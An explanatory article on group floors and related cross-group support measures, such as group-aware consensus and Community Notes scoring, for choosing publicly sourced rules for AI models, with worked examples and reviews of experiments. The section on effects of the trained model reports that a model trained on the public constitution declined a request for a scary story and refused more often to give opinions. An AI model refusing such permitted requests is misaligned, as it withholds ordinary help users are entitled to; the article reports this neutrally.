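# Requiring a minimum of support from every group before a public rule for AI is adopted

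## What a group floor is and how public votes become AI rules

A group floor is a fixed minimum level of support that a proposal must reach in every group of participants to be adopted, however much support it has overall. Since 2023, AI companies and researchers have asked members of the public how AI models should behave, and a group floor is one way to decide which of the public's proposals become rules. The groups can be age brackets, political parties, speakers of different languages, or sets of people whom software sorts together because they vote alike.

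Some people want a floor because a lasting majority can outvote the same minority on every question. Arash Abizadeh argues in *Counter-Majoritarian Democracy* that the majoritarian view of democracy fails to explain this inequality. Others oppose a floor because it lets a small group block what most people want.

### How written principles steer a model

A language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as Claude and ChatGPT, first learns from a very large body of text and then goes through further training that shapes how it answers. Constitutional AI is a method for that further training in which a written list of principles, the constitution, replaces much of the guidance that human raters would otherwise give. *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022) describes two stages. In the first, the model answers prompts that people wrote to draw out harmful replies, criticises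 each answer using a principle from the list, and rewrites it. The researchers then train a model on the rewritten answers. In the second stage, the model produces two answers to the same prompt, and a model judges which of them fits a principle better. The researchers use many such judgements to train a preference model, a program that scores answers. The scores then serve as the reward in reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and reward.

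That experiment used only about ten principles. Bai and colleagues say they chose them in a fairly ad hoc way, and thought a larger set of stakeholders should redevelop them. A model policy is any written rule about how an AI model should behave, such as one principle in a constitution.

Companies have since moved towards longer documents. In January 2026 Anthropic, the maker of Claude, replaced its list of standalone principles with a text that explains the reasons behind the values it wants the model to have. It kept a few fixed prohibitions, for example on giving significant help with a bioweapons attack. A public vote on short statements produces the kind of list that Anthropic replaced. The company could still use such statements, but somebody would have to add explanations that the public had not voted on.

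When a vote adopts no rule, the default applies, which for an AI model is usually the developer's own choice. A small number of developers mostly decide which values a model has, as Anthropic wrote in its policy memo *Collective Constitutional AI* (2023). OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, writes its own account of intended behaviour, the Model Spec, and uses it in training and evaluation. Governments can depend on developers in the same way. Beltoft, Vistrup and colleagues (2026) argue in *Living constitutions* that a country that builds a national model without writing a constitution for it will at best end up with the norms of the large AI companies.

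Blocking a proposal is less neutral than it looks, because it leaves the developer's default in place. Suppose participants vote on the statement "The AI should add a warning to all medical advice" and a group floor blocks it. The model will still answer medical questions in whatever way its developer has chosen. The group that blocked the statement may like that result less than the one it voted against.

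### How the public supplies principles

Polis is open-source software for surveys in which the participants write the questions. According to the Computational Democracy Project's *Polis*, participants submit statements of under 140 characters, which the software shows semi-randomly to other participants. Each person clicks agree, disagree or pass, and doesn't have to vote on every statement.

Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *Collective Constitutional AI*, used a modified version of Polis to gather principles from about 1,000 US adults, and then trained a model on the outcome. Several steps lay between the votes and the training:

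- Moderators removed duplicates, nonsense and offensive statements, along with statements that a constitution could not put into effect. "The AI should report illegal activity" went out on that last ground, since the model had no means of reporting anything.
- The researchers selected the statements with the best support across groups and merged those that said nearly the same thing.
- They reworded the result as instructions. "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful", the form that suits a method in which a model compares two answers.

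A group floor would apply only to the selection of statements. A group could block a statement, but it would still have no control over which statements the moderators leave out or how the merged statements are worded.

To protect minorities, Huang and colleagues ranked statements by a score that combines the support in each group. This score is related to the group floor, but it sets no minimum for any one group. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) describes the process as a kind of majority rule, in which the principles that most participants choose govern the model, but that description would fit selection by overall support instead.

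Companies can also consult the public without asking anyone to vote on a rule. For OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025), about 1,000 people in 19 countries ranked four possible answers to each of a set of prompts. OpenAI used the rankings to identify possible changes to its Model Spec, then adopted some, deferred others and set others aside after internal review. It did not take the final proposals back to the participants, so the level of support for the resulting rules in each group is unknown. Applying a group floor would have required another vote. *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents* (Anthis, Burke and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer design in which AI agents interview people and then argue on their behalf.

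### Support rates, thresholds and floors

A proposal's support rate in a group is the share of the group's members who agree with it. When only some members have voted, the rate is an estimate based on their votes. The Computational Democracy Project's *Group Informed Consensus* gives the basic calculation, the number of agree votes divided by the total number of votes the group cast on the proposal.

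A group's support rate depends on whether passes are counted. If 150 people in a group agree, 90 disagree and 60 pass, the rate is 50% with the passes in the total and 62.5% without them, so an organiser who sets a floor of 55% has to decide beforehand whether to count passes. The rate is also less reliable when few people vote. If only 20 members of a small group see a statement, a single vote moves the rate by five percentage points, and the statement may meet or miss the floor by chance.

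An overall threshold adopts a proposal when the share of the whole population that supports it reaches a fixed level. *Where Should Society Draw the Line?* (Dong, Kraiczy and colleagues, 2026) formally defines it as a rule that, given n voters and a level α between 0 and 1, accepts every option that at least αn voters approve. The paper leaves α open, since some decisions may call for 90% approval and 40% may be enough for others.

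A group floor also needs a partition, which divides the participants into groups so that each person is in exactly one. If r(g) is the support rate in group g and f is the floor, the rule adopts a proposal when r(g) ≥ f for every group g. Equivalently, the lowest group rate, called the minimum group support, must be at least f.

*Using Collective Dialogues and AI to Find Common Ground* (2025) describes a group floor used outside AI policy, in a project with Israeli and Palestinian peacebuilders. The researchers kept statements whose lowest agreement rate across demographic groups was above a set level. They noted that with many groups, a good statement can be excluded because the software predicts, perhaps wrongly, that one subgroup dislikes it. They therefore added a second set of statements chosen by a different method.

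Stipulated groups are groups that organisers fix before the vote by a stated trait, such as age, party or language. *Democratic Policy Development using Collective Dialogues and AI* (Konya, Schirch and colleagues, 2023), for example, reported support for its guidelines for AI assistants by age, gender, religion, race, education and political party. Each trait partitions the participants separately, so each person counts in six groups, and a floor that covers all six traits is harder for a proposal to meet than a floor that covers one.

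Discovered groups come from the votes themselves. Polis uses a clustering algorithm to group people who have voted similarly, and calls the results opinion groups. The Computational Democracy Project's *Opinion Groups* says there is no one right way to find them. Participants cannot know in advance which groups will hold a veto, because the groups form only as the votes come in.

### A worked example

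Suppose 1,000 people vote, 700 from group A and 300 from group B. A proposal has the support of 90% of group A and 25% of group B. That is 630 people plus 75, or 705, so overall support is 70.5%. The proposal passes an overall threshold of 60% but fails a group floor of 50%, because only 25% of group B supports it.

A second proposal has the support of 62% of each group, or 434 people in A and 186 in B. Its overall support is also 62%, well below the first proposal's, but it passes both rules.

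The overall figure for the first proposal does not show that 225 of the 295 people who do not support it are in group B. Dong and colleagues point out more generally that the same approval total can result from scattered disapproval or from the shared objection of a cohesive minority. If the same 295 people had been spread evenly over both groups, support would have been 70.5% in each group and the proposal would have met the floor.

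The two rules also differ in how many people it takes to block a proposal. Under the overall threshold of 60%, at least 401 of the 1,000 must withhold their support. Under the floor of 50%, 151 members of group B are enough. If B had only 20 members, 11 would be enough.

A group floor is always at least as strict as a threshold for overall support set at the same level. Overall support is the average of the groups' support rates, weighted by group size, and an average cannot be lower than its lowest value. Any proposal that meets a 50% floor therefore has at least 50% support overall. The first proposal shows that a proposal can have at least 50% support overall and still fail to meet the floor.

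### Supermajorities, weights and reserved seats

People sometimes confuse a group floor with three other devices meant to restrain majorities. The table applies two of them to the same proposals. It leaves out the third, reserved seats, because they determine who votes but not how much support a proposal needs.

| Rule | First proposal (90% of A, 25% of B) | Second proposal (62% of A, 62% of B) |
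|---|---|---|
| Overall threshold of 60% | 70.5%, passes | 62%, passes |
| Supermajority of two thirds | 70.5%, passes | 62%, fails |
| Equal-weight average of the two groups, at least 50% | 57.5%, passes | 62%, passes |
| Group floor of 50% | lowest rate 25%, fails | lowest rate 62%, passes |

A supermajority is an overall threshold set well above one half. It requires more supporters, regardless of which group they belong to. In the example, a two-thirds rule gives the opposite result from the floor on both proposals. It adopts the one that most of group B does not support and rejects the one that has majorities in both groups. A supermajority could protect group B, but the threshold would have to be very high. If everyone in A supports a proposal, guaranteeing 50% support in B requires an overall threshold of 85%. For a group that makes up 5% of the population, the figure is 97.5%. Few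 proposals would pass at those levels. Some constitutions instead count the same votes in two ways. An amendment in Australia needs a majority of all voters and majorities in four of the six states. This is close to a floor but weaker, because an amendment can pass even if two states vote no.

Weighting gives some groups a larger say in an average than their numbers alone would. In *AI of the People, by the People, for the People*, Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues (2026) want collective decisions at every stage of AI development, and they expect that the weights of stakeholder groups may need to change from one stage to the next. With equal weights for A and B, the first proposal scores 57.5%, the midpoint between 90% and 25%. Group B now counts for more than its 300 members would in a plain vote, but the proposal still gets past 50% because strong support in A makes up for weak support in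 B. To bring the score below 50%, the organisers would have to give B more than 61.5% of the total weight, which would make each member of B count for nearly four members of A. A group floor prevents this compensation, because a proposal fails if B's support is below the floor, however strong its support in A.

Reserved seats guarantee a group a place in the body that decides. For example, group B might hold three seats on a council of ten that drafts model policies. Its representatives can raise objections early, propose changes and bargain for votes, while people who can only click agree or disagree on a finished statement can do none of these things. But if the council decides by simple majority, the seven members from group A can outvote them every time. An organiser can prevent this by requiring a majority of each group's seats as well as a majority of the whole council. This is a group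 floor among the representatives, and it protects the members of group B only to the extent that their three representatives vote as they would.

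## Three ways to measure support across groups

Bridging means ranking proposals by how much people who usually disagree with each other approve of them. Three ways to measure this are the lowest support rate in any group, group-aware consensus (used by Polis), and the Community Notes score (used by the social media platform X). They can rank the same proposals differently, and a cut-off has a different effect on each.

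Four proposals illustrate how the measures differ. As in the earlier example, group A has 700 people and group B has 300, and everyone votes either agree or disagree. Each proposal is named for its percentage support in A and then B. Proposals 90/25 and 62/62 come from that example, and 95/55 and 85/40 are new.

### Minimum group support

Konya and colleagues define this measure as the lowest support rate in any group, b = min(a1, ..., aN), where N is the number of groups and a1 to aN are their support rates. With two groups, it is 62% when support is 62/62, 55% for 95/55, 40% for 85/40 and 25% for 90/25. Researchers also call it diverse approval or cross-group agreement. *Algorithmic Approaches to Opinion Selection for Online Deliberation* (2026) uses it with political groups as the baseline for bridging when comparing ways to select opinions.

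The formula has the same form as the egalitarian welfare function, also called Rawlsian after the philosopher John Rawls, which rates a situation by the welfare of the worst-off person. As Konya and colleagues point out, minimum group support puts groups in the place of individuals. The worst-off person therefore loses the protection that the original function gives. If she objects to a proposal that 90% of her group agree with, the group's support is still 90%. A support rate reflects how many people object, but not how badly the proposal would affect them.

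The measure depends only on the lowest support rate among the groups. A proposal at 99/61 would rank below one at 62/62, although 876 people would support the first and only 620 the second. Konya and colleagues describe the top-ranked responses as roughly those with high overall agreement and a small gap between the most and least favourable groups. This description fits the usual result, but 99/61 shows that a proposal with much more support can rank lower because of one percentage point in one group.

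### Group-aware consensus

Polis multiplies the groups' support rates instead of taking the lowest. The Computational Democracy Project first estimates each group's rate as

P = (agrees + 1) / (votes + 2)

and then takes the product over all groups, GAC = P1 × P2 × ... × PN. For 95/55 the estimates are 666/702 and 166/302, or about 0.95 and 0.55, and the product is 0.52. The other proposals score 0.38 (62/62), 0.34 (85/40) and 0.23 (90/25). The product therefore puts 95/55 ahead of 62/62, while minimum group support puts them the other way round. Very strong support in A makes up for weaker support in B, but only to a degree, because no rate can exceed 1.

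The added 1 and 2 smooth the estimates by giving a group that has not voted yet a rate of one half and pulling rates based on a few votes towards one half. If all three voters in a tiny group agree, the estimate is 80%, whereas if all 300 voters in a larger group agree, it is 99.7%. Smoothing keeps a handful of votes from driving the product close to zero. But a tiny group can also limit a proposal's score while agreeing with it unanimously, since a product that includes a rate of 80% cannot be higher than 0.80.

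Polis includes passes in the number of votes. Suppose that in each of two groups 80 people agree, 20 pass and nobody disagrees. Each rate is 81/102, or 79%, and the product is 0.63. If passes were left out, each rate would be 81/82, or 99%, and the product would be 0.98. Counting passes lowers the product more than it lowers a single group's rate, because the reduction applies once for every group.

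A cut-off on the product of the groups' support rates also sets a minimum for each group. If the product is at least t, every group's rate must be at least t, because multiplying a rate by numbers no larger than 1 cannot increase it. Huang and colleagues, who had two opinion groups, ended up with an effective cut-off of 0.723. They were filling a list of a set length rather than trying to set a minimum, but the cut-off excluded any statement with estimated support below 72.3% in either group. A statement with 72.3% support in one group passed only if the other group was unanimous. With 80% in one group, it needed 90.4% in the other, and with equal support, it needed 85% in both.

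The same cut-off becomes stricter as the number of groups grows:

| Number of groups | Equal support needed in every group for a product of 0.723 | Product if every group is at 90% |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 85.0% | 0.81 |
| 3 | 89.8% | 0.73 |
| 4 | 92.2% | 0.66 |
| 5 | 93.7% | 0.59 |

Polis sets the number of groups, between two and five, based on the votes. An organiser who announces a cut-off of 0.723 in advance therefore doesn't know whether a statement with 90% support in every group will pass.

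A geometric mean, the Nth root of the product, would remove this effect. If every group is at 90%, the geometric mean is 0.90 with either two groups or five. For any fixed number of groups, it ranks proposals exactly as the product does. However, it gives each group a weaker guarantee. If all the other groups were unanimous, a cut-off of 0.85 on the geometric mean would allow support as low as 72% in one of two groups, or 44% in one of five. An organiser who wants the standard and the guarantee to stay the same for any number of groups would have to use minimum group support, or add a separate minimum to the geometric mean.

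### The Community Notes score

Community Notes is a feature of X, formerly Twitter, in which users write notes that add context to misleading posts and other users rate the notes as helpful or not. It began under the name Birdwatch. Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues (2022), in *Birdwatch*, describe a model that predicts the rating r that user u will give to note n, where 1 means helpful and 0 means unhelpful:

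predicted r = μ + i_u + i_n + f_u × f_n

- μ is the general tendency of raters to find notes helpful.
- i_u is the leniency of this rater.
- i_n is the helpfulness of the note that the other terms do not account for. This is the note's score.
- f_u and f_n are the positions of the rater and the note on a scale of viewpoints. Their product is positive when both are on the same side and negative when they are on opposite sides.

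The software estimates all of these numbers together from the ratings by minimizing the squared prediction errors plus a penalty for large values. The penalty weight is 0.15 for μ, i_u and i_n, five times the 0.03 for f_u and f_n, which favors explaining a rating by shared viewpoint over explaining it by the note's general helpfulness. If only raters on one side like a note, the model attributes most of their support to f_u × f_n. For i_n to be high, raters with different viewpoints have to find the note helpful.

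X's main scorer can publish a note only if i_n is at least 0.40. The note's slant, f_n, must also be between −0.5 and 0.5, and the note must pass several other checks, such as a minimum surplus of helpful over unhelpful ratings (Laprevotte, 2026, *Needs More Ratings*).

The software doesn't require anyone to name the groups. It has no information about raters' party, age or language. It places each rater on a continuous scale based on their past ratings, whereas Polis sorts people into clusters. Wojcik and colleagues used a survey to test whether the notes the software selects appeal across parties. Democrats found these notes about 3 percentage points more helpful than notes chosen by simpler methods, such as requiring 84% of ratings to be helpful, and Republicans found them about 10 points more helpful.

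However, the scale has only one dimension. Wojcik and colleagues found that adding a second improved predictions only a little in their data. That is a reasonable ground for leaving it out of a model of how Twitter users rate notes, but a single dimension may not protect a minority whose objections are unrelated to the main political divide. If speakers of a small language oppose a proposal and are spread evenly along the scale, their votes lower i_n only slightly, as any scattered opposition would.

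To put the four proposals through the model, some values for the voters are necessary, which the software would normally estimate from their votes on many other proposals. Assume that μ + i_u is 0.2 for everyone, that members of A are at +0.5 on the scale and that members of B are at −0.5. If the model fits both groups' support rates, then

i_n + 0.5 f_n = (support in A) − 0.2

i_n − 0.5 f_n = (support in B) − 0.2

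Therefore, i_n is the midpoint of the two support rates minus 0.2, and f_n is the difference between the two rates. With 1,000 votes, the penalties change these values by less than 0.01.

| Proposal | Overall support | Minimum group support | Group-aware consensus | Note term i_n | Slant f_n |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 62/62 | 62% | 62% | 0.38 | 0.420 | 0.00 |
| 95/55 | 83% | 55% | 0.52 | 0.550 | 0.40 |
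| 85/40 | 71.5% | 40% | 0.34 | 0.425 | 0.45 |
| 90/25 | 70.5% | 25% | 0.23 | 0.375 | 0.65 |

Three proposals meet both conditions, including 85/40, which most of group B does not support and which a group floor of 50% would block. Its note term is slightly higher than that of 62/62. In this simple case the note term works like the equal-weight average in the earlier example, except that the limit on slant stops support in A from making up for low support in B once the gap reaches 50 points. The outcome also depends on the assumed values. If the voters were more lenient, with μ + i_u at 0.3, every note term would be 0.1 lower and only 95/55 would pass.

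The survey by Wojcik and colleagues had a similar result. Nearly 80% of Democrats but only close to half of Republicans found the model's selected notes helpful. The survey included notes that scored somewhat below the threshold for publication, so the figures for published notes may be better.

### How the Community Notes score depends on the number of ratings

A support rate of 80% is the same whether 40 or 400 people vote, apart from a little smoothing. The Community Notes score rises with the number of ratings even when their average stays the same. Laprevotte calculates that the penalty on i_n has the effect of giving every note about nine extra ratings of zero. If a note has k ratings, and m is the average of what remains of each rating after subtracting μ, i_u and f_u × f_n, then

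i_n = m × k / (k + 8.97)

A note with m = 0.50 scores 0.26 after 10 ratings and does not reach 0.40 until it has 36. The delay makes it harder for a few chance ratings, or a few coordinated accounts, to get a note published. It also holds back notes that raters like. Laprevotte examined 529,847 unpublished notes that met every other condition in a reconstruction of X's main scorer. About a third had a high enough average but too few ratings. Among such notes at least 180 days old, 44% had received no further ratings from qualified raters after the first day. Since late 2025, X has also used a second model that can publish notes with fewer ratings.

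An organiser who used the score for a public consultation would need to recalculate this effect. The figure of nine is 0.15 times the average number of ratings per note, about 60. If statements averaged 200 votes each, the same setting would add the equivalent of 30 zero votes to every statement, and one that only 40 people had seen would lose over 40% of its score.

An extra favourable rating can also lower a note's score. With support rates, one more agree vote never lowers a group's rate as long as the groups stay the same, so it never lowers the minimum or the product. Social choice theorists call this property monotonicity, and Laprevotte shows that the Community Notes score lacks it. Suppose a note has 40 ratings whose remainders add up to 19.6. Its score is 19.6/48.97, or just over 0.400, so it passes. Then a lenient rater, for whom the model predicts a rating of 0.8 before i_n is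 taken into account, rates the note as helpful. The remainder is 1 − 0.8 = 0.2, which is positive but below the 0.40 that the note needs on average. The score falls to 19.8/49.97, or 0.396, and the note no longer passes.

The calculation holds the other terms fixed. When the software re-estimates them, a favourable rating from someone on the note's own side can lower i_n in another way, because the model may attribute more of the note's support to the note's slant. In a vote on model policies, a participant could therefore help block a statement by agreeing with it. Laprevotte proposes a rule that adds up support and opposition on each side without averaging them. Under this rule, an extra supporting rating cannot undo a decision to publish.

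### When a ranking becomes a floor

Of the three measures, only minimum group support directly provides a floor, and only when the organiser compares it with a fixed level. When it is used to rank comments, it guarantees no particular level of support. *Representative Ranking for Deliberation in the Public Sphere* (2025) gives an example in which three of five comments must be selected and there are two groups of six people. One person in each group approves of the same three comments, and nobody else does. Each of the other two comments has at least four supporters, all in one group, so its minimum group support is zero. The ranking selects the three comments with a minimum of one sixth, although ten of the twelve people approve of none of them. None of the five comments would meet a 50% floor.

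Group-aware consensus is likewise only a ranking until someone adds a cut-off. The cut-off then sets a floor at the same level for support in every group, and usually requires more than that. The Community Notes score already has cut-offs, but they apply to fitted terms, not support rates. In the example with A and B, the two conditions together exclude any proposal with support of 35% or less in either group. That figure depends on the voters' assumed leniency and positions, so it would change whenever the software re-estimated them, and an organiser could not promise it to a group before the vote.

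Combining measures can also remove the minimum for each group. In *Using Collective Dialogues and AI to Find Common Ground*, the researchers added a second set of statements to those that met their group minimum. The added statements had to meet only a cut-off on the Community Notes terms, which required them to be close to a point with no slant and a high note term. A statement could therefore reach the next stage without the minimum support in every group.

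## AI rule-making experiments that measured support group by group

In several experiments, members of the public have helped write rules for AI models while researchers measured support in each group. Only Konya, Ovadya and colleagues (2024), in *Chain of Alignment*, required a fixed minimum of support from every group before adopting a proposal. The other researchers ranked proposals by group support or measured it at the end. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic appears to have committed to such a minimum.

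### Collective Constitutional AI

In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a research organisation, ran the experiment for which Huang and colleagues gathered principles through Polis. They recruited 1,002 US adults to match the population in age, gender, income and region, and screened out people unfamiliar with generative AI. Participants had to vote on at least 30 statements before they could add their own, which reduced duplicates and nonsense.

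The participants wrote 1,127 statements, of which 275 remained after moderation, and cast 38,252 votes. Polis sorted the voters into two opinion groups. Group-aware consensus for the remaining statements ranged from 0.04 to 0.96, with a median of 0.70. If support is equal in both groups, 0.04 corresponds to 20% support in each, 0.70 to about 84% and 0.96 to 98%. At least half of the statements had estimated support of 70% or more in both groups.

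To decide how many statements to keep, the researchers counted the distinct ideas in Anthropic's own constitution and found 95. They then went down the ranking until the public's list also contained 95 ideas, which set the effective cut-off at 0.723. They reasoned that a list of similar length was less likely to cause problems in training and would make the two constitutions easier to compare. They acknowledged that the threshold had no "true" reference point. The protection for each opinion group therefore depended on how many ideas a company document contained. If Anthropic's constitution had contained 150 ideas, the researchers would have gone further down the ranking and accepted statements with weaker support in at least one group.

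Chance probably decided whether some statements near the cut-off got in. The 275 statements averaged at most 139 votes each. If the two groups cast equal numbers of votes, that is about 70 per group, and an 85% support rate has a margin of error of about 8 percentage points. The median score was only slightly below the cut-off, so a somewhat different set of voters could have changed which statements got in.

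Huang and colleagues list some of the statements they left out. Several had little support overall, including "AI should be an ordained minister", "AI should have emotion" and "AI should not give advice". A threshold for overall support would also have excluded these. Two others failed because the opinion groups disagreed about them: a statement that the AI should put the common good above individual rights, and "The AI should prioritize personal responsibility and individual liberty over collective welfare".

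The final constitution does include more general versions of both values. It favours responses that encourage the common good and responses that respect human autonomy, but it does not rank the two. Huang and colleagues left such trade-offs to the model. Excluding both statements kept each group from imposing its order of priority on the other. However, the model still has to answer questions in which the two values conflict, and neither group controls how it answers them.

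### Effects on the trained model

The final public constitution had 75 principles. Anthropic's *Public constitution from the Collective Constitutional AI public input process* compares them with the 58 principles the company had written itself and estimates that about half of the concepts and values overlap. The public's list puts more emphasis on objectivity and on accessibility for people with disabilities. It has no close match for Anthropic's principles about content suitable for children or about not giving the impression of medical authority.

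Huang and colleagues trained one model on each constitution and kept everything else the same. The Elo scores in the table come from people who compared the models' answers in pairs. A higher score means people preferred that model more often.

| Test | Public constitution | Anthropic's constitution |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge and language (MMLU) | 72.3% | 72.4% |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 85.6% | 85.2% |
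| Helpfulness (Elo) | 6 ± 9 | 8 ± 9 |
| Harmlessness (Elo) | 0 ± 9 | 22 ± 9 |

Only the difference in harmlessness in the table is statistically significant, and only barely. A gap of 22 Elo points means raters would prefer the model with Anthropic's constitution in about 53% of comparisons. On BBQ, a test of social stereotypes, the public model showed less bias in all nine categories, which include age, religion and disability. On a test that compares a model's answers with US opinion surveys, the public model matched every political group slightly less well, by 2 to 3 percentage points. The researchers attribute this to the model refusing more often to give opinions.

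A few differences between the models each seem to come from a single principle. One public principle favours the "least scary" response. When the researchers asked for a very scary story about death, the public model declined and the other model wrote one. The statement behind this principle had at least 72% support in both groups, but people who agreed with it may not have been thinking of requests for horror stories. A group floor would have the same limitation, because it measures support for a rule's wording, not for how a model behaves after training on it.

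These results compare a public list with a company's list. They do not show how selecting statements by group support affected the model, because the researchers did not train a third model on the statements with the highest overall support. The researchers also chose not to break down the votes by demographic group, partly for privacy and partly because they did not want to claim to speak for particular groups. The public constitution may therefore contain principles that most members of some religious or ethnic minority reject. The experiment did not change the Claude that customers used, which Anthropic trained on its own constitution.

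### Three policies for AI assistants

In a 2023 study that was part of OpenAI's Democratic Inputs to AI programme, Konya and colleagues used groups specified in advance. They developed three policies for AI assistants, on medical advice, vaccine information, and wars and conflicts. Each policy took about two weeks to develop, cost about $10,000, and involved more than 1,500 people from samples balanced to resemble the US public.

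Between 200 and 300 people first learned about the topic, wrote responses to open questions and voted on some of one another's responses. Software predicted how each person would have voted on the rest. The researchers selected the responses whose lowest support in any group was highest, and the language model GPT-4 turned them into policy clauses. Experts then revised the policy, a second set of participants commented on it, and about 1,000 people voted on the final version.

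One clause from the vaccine policy's drafting stage shows how group support entered the process. A participant had suggested that when a user wants vaccine information for a health decision, the AI should give priority to reputable medical sources and stress the value of consulting a professional. The lowest estimated agreement in any group was 60%. GPT-4 produced a clause telling the AI to link to reputable medical sources and peer-reviewed studies. It also rated how strongly the response supported the clause, on a scale from 0 to 1, and gave it 0.8. The justification score is the product of the two numbers:

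0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48

A clause can reach that score with different levels of group support. If a response fully implied the clause (a rating of 1), minimum group support of 48% would be enough. The score is based on agreement with the original response, which did not mention links or peer-reviewed studies.

The process typically generated 30 to 40 clauses, from which the facilitators picked 7 to 15. They wanted clauses that were well justified but also diverse and coherent, so they could pass over a high-scoring clause in favor of one on a different subject. The experts could also add material that had not come from the public. After doctors pointed out that the draft medical policy did not define a trusted source, the team added a ranking with medical society guidelines first and doctors' opinions last.

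In the final public vote on these changes, overall support was 75% for the medical policy, 78% for the vaccine policy and 81% for the policy on wars and conflicts. The lowest support in any demographic group was between 70% and 75%, depending on the policy. The team had chosen vaccines as a politically divisive subject, but support for that policy was at least 72% among Democrats, independents and Republicans alike. The researchers divided the participants into demographic groups of at least 100 people, so a single vote could change a group's support by no more than one percentage point.

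All three policies would have met a floor of 70% support in every group, although the team set no such condition. Some individual clauses would not have met it. Overall support for single clauses ranged from 63% to 95%, so at least one clause had 63% support or less in some group. An organiser would adopt that clause as part of its policy if the floor applied to whole policies, but would reject it if the floor applied to each clause.

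The support figures may also be too high. Participants were more enthusiastic about AI than Americans in a comparable Pew Research Center survey, and enthusiasts were more likely to support the policies. Konya and colleagues estimate that actual support could be as much as 10% lower in the vote on medical advice, the most skewed case. A correction of that size could move a policy from just above a 70% floor to below it.

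### A group floor for objectives

In *Chain of Alignment*, Konya and several of the same researchers separated what an AI should achieve from how it should behave. They argue that people who vote on a rule mix their values with their predictions about its effects. Two voters may both want a chatbot to keep a person in crisis safe, but disagree about a rule because they expect different results from it. They therefore asked the public to vote only on objectives, and asked mental health experts to write the rules.

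The study covered three kinds of conversation with a chatbot: general questions about mental health, non-urgent problems and high-risk situations. For each kind, about 300 people took part in a first dialogue and about 300 in a second. The first dialogue produced more than 1,000 statements about good outcomes, bad outcomes and values. GPT-4 drafted objectives from the statements that more than roughly 50% of every group supported, and seven experts revised the drafts.

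At this stage, the group figures were mostly predictions, because only about ten participants voted on each statement and software estimated the other votes. A group that made up a tenth of the participants would have cast about one real vote per statement, so this study, like the peacebuilder project, risked excluding statements because of wrong predictions.

The participants in the second dialogue voted directly on every objective. Konya and colleagues kept an objective only if it had more than 75% support overall and more than 66% in every group. They grouped participants by nine traits, including age, religion, political party, household income and excitement about AI. The overall threshold can exclude an objective that passes in every group, such as one with 70% support in each. The researchers call the two thresholds "somewhat arbitrary" and say they loosely based them on the idea of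 a supermajority.

The resulting sets of objectives had 96% to 98% support overall and 92% to 96% in the least supportive group. These figures are far above the floor, but they apply to each set as a whole. The researchers do not report how many individual objectives failed, so it is unclear whether the 66% condition ever blocked one that met the 75% condition.

They suggest that support was higher than for the 2023 policies because objectives are easier to agree on. The examples make this plausible. One good outcome is that the user better understands the issue or diagnosis, and one bad outcome is that the user develops harmful stereotypes about mental health. Few people in any group would vote against either. The sample may also have contributed, since 29% of participants were more excited than concerned about AI, compared with 10% in a Pew survey, and 19% were more concerned than excited,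 compared with 52%.

A few people in a small group could have blocked a less popular proposal. Hispanic participants made up about 6% of the sample, compared with 19% of US adults. At the sample's rate, a vote of 300 people would include 18 Hispanic participants. If the researchers had counted them as a separate group, seven of them could have blocked an objective by withholding their support.

The floor applied to the objectives but not to the rules. The experts wrote between 9 and 27 rules for each kind of conversation and judged whether each one would help or hurt the objectives. For example, the public voted on the objective that a user in a high-risk situation avoids impulsive actions. One rule the experts matched to this objective was that the chatbot should avoid unsolicited advice on personal decisions. A group that supports the objective might still reject the rule, but the groups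 did not vote on rules.

For each rule, the researchers subtracted the share of experts who expected it to hurt an objective from the share who expected it to help, then averaged the results over all objectives. The averages ranged from 0.13 to 0.65, so the experts did not think every rule would contribute strongly to the public's objectives.

The researchers then used the rules to score 65 chatbot responses and compared the scores with the experts' ratings. The correlation was 0.84, where 1 would be perfect agreement. The rules were therefore a good guide to what these experts thought the objectives required, but the researchers did not test whether the public would have rated the responses the same way.

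### Israeli and Palestinian peacebuilders

*Using Collective Dialogues and AI to Find Common Ground* describes dialogues that tested similar methods outside AI policy, under harder conditions. They took place between April and July 2024, during the war that followed the attack of October 7th, 2023. The organisers treated Israeli Jews, Palestinian citizens of Israel, and Palestinians from the West Bank and Gaza as three sides. They feared that having only two sides would marginalise Palestinian citizens of Israel, who may not fully identify with either.

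Each side first held its own dialogue, in which participants discussed their values and the "red lines" they would not cross or would not accept the others crossing. About 120 people then took part in a joint dialogue in Hebrew, Arabic and English. A language model condensed statements with broad support, representatives of all sides reviewed the wording, and the participants voted on the result without any predicted votes.

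Five demands to world leaders each had at least 90% agreement on every side. One of them, "An immediate ceasefire and release of all hostages", had at least 92%. Five messages to residents of the region each had at least 84%. The lowest figure was for a call to end the occupation and the expansion of settlements, and the highest, 96%, was for recognising the right of both peoples to self-determination.

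The researchers used minimum agreement partly to give each side equal influence despite their different numbers of participants. They did not publish results for individual sides because these could be used to stir up division, so readers cannot tell which side had 84% agreement or how many people that percentage represents.

The high figures are good evidence that people on opposing sides of a war can agree on specific political demands. They are weak evidence of what the wider Israeli and Palestinian populations think, because all the participants were peacebuilders who had chosen to take part. *Using Collective Dialogues and AI to Find Common Ground* also warns that selecting statements by agreement tends to favour bland or abstract ones. AI rules have the same problem. For example, the public constitution includes a principle of choosing the response with "the most good qualities", which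 hardly anyone would oppose but which gives a model little guidance.

### Public views on common ground found by AI

Konya's team and the organisers of the peacebuilder dialogues used AI to turn people's responses into proposals. The Collective Intelligence Project asked about this use of AI in the ninth round of its Global Dialogues (2026), a survey of 1,103 people in 69 countries. Of those who answered, 38.0% said that AI should help find common ground whenever it might be useful, and 13.5% would base new policy or rules on common ground identified by AI.

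Respondents were generally more willing to accept help from AI than decisions by it. For community decisions, 49.7% preferred that AI explain the issues and people decide. Even if AI decides more accurately than humans, 65.8% said, it should never decide the rules everyone lives under. The low figure of 13.5% is a reason to put AI-drafted proposals to a human vote, as the experiments above did, but it isn't evidence for or against a group floor.

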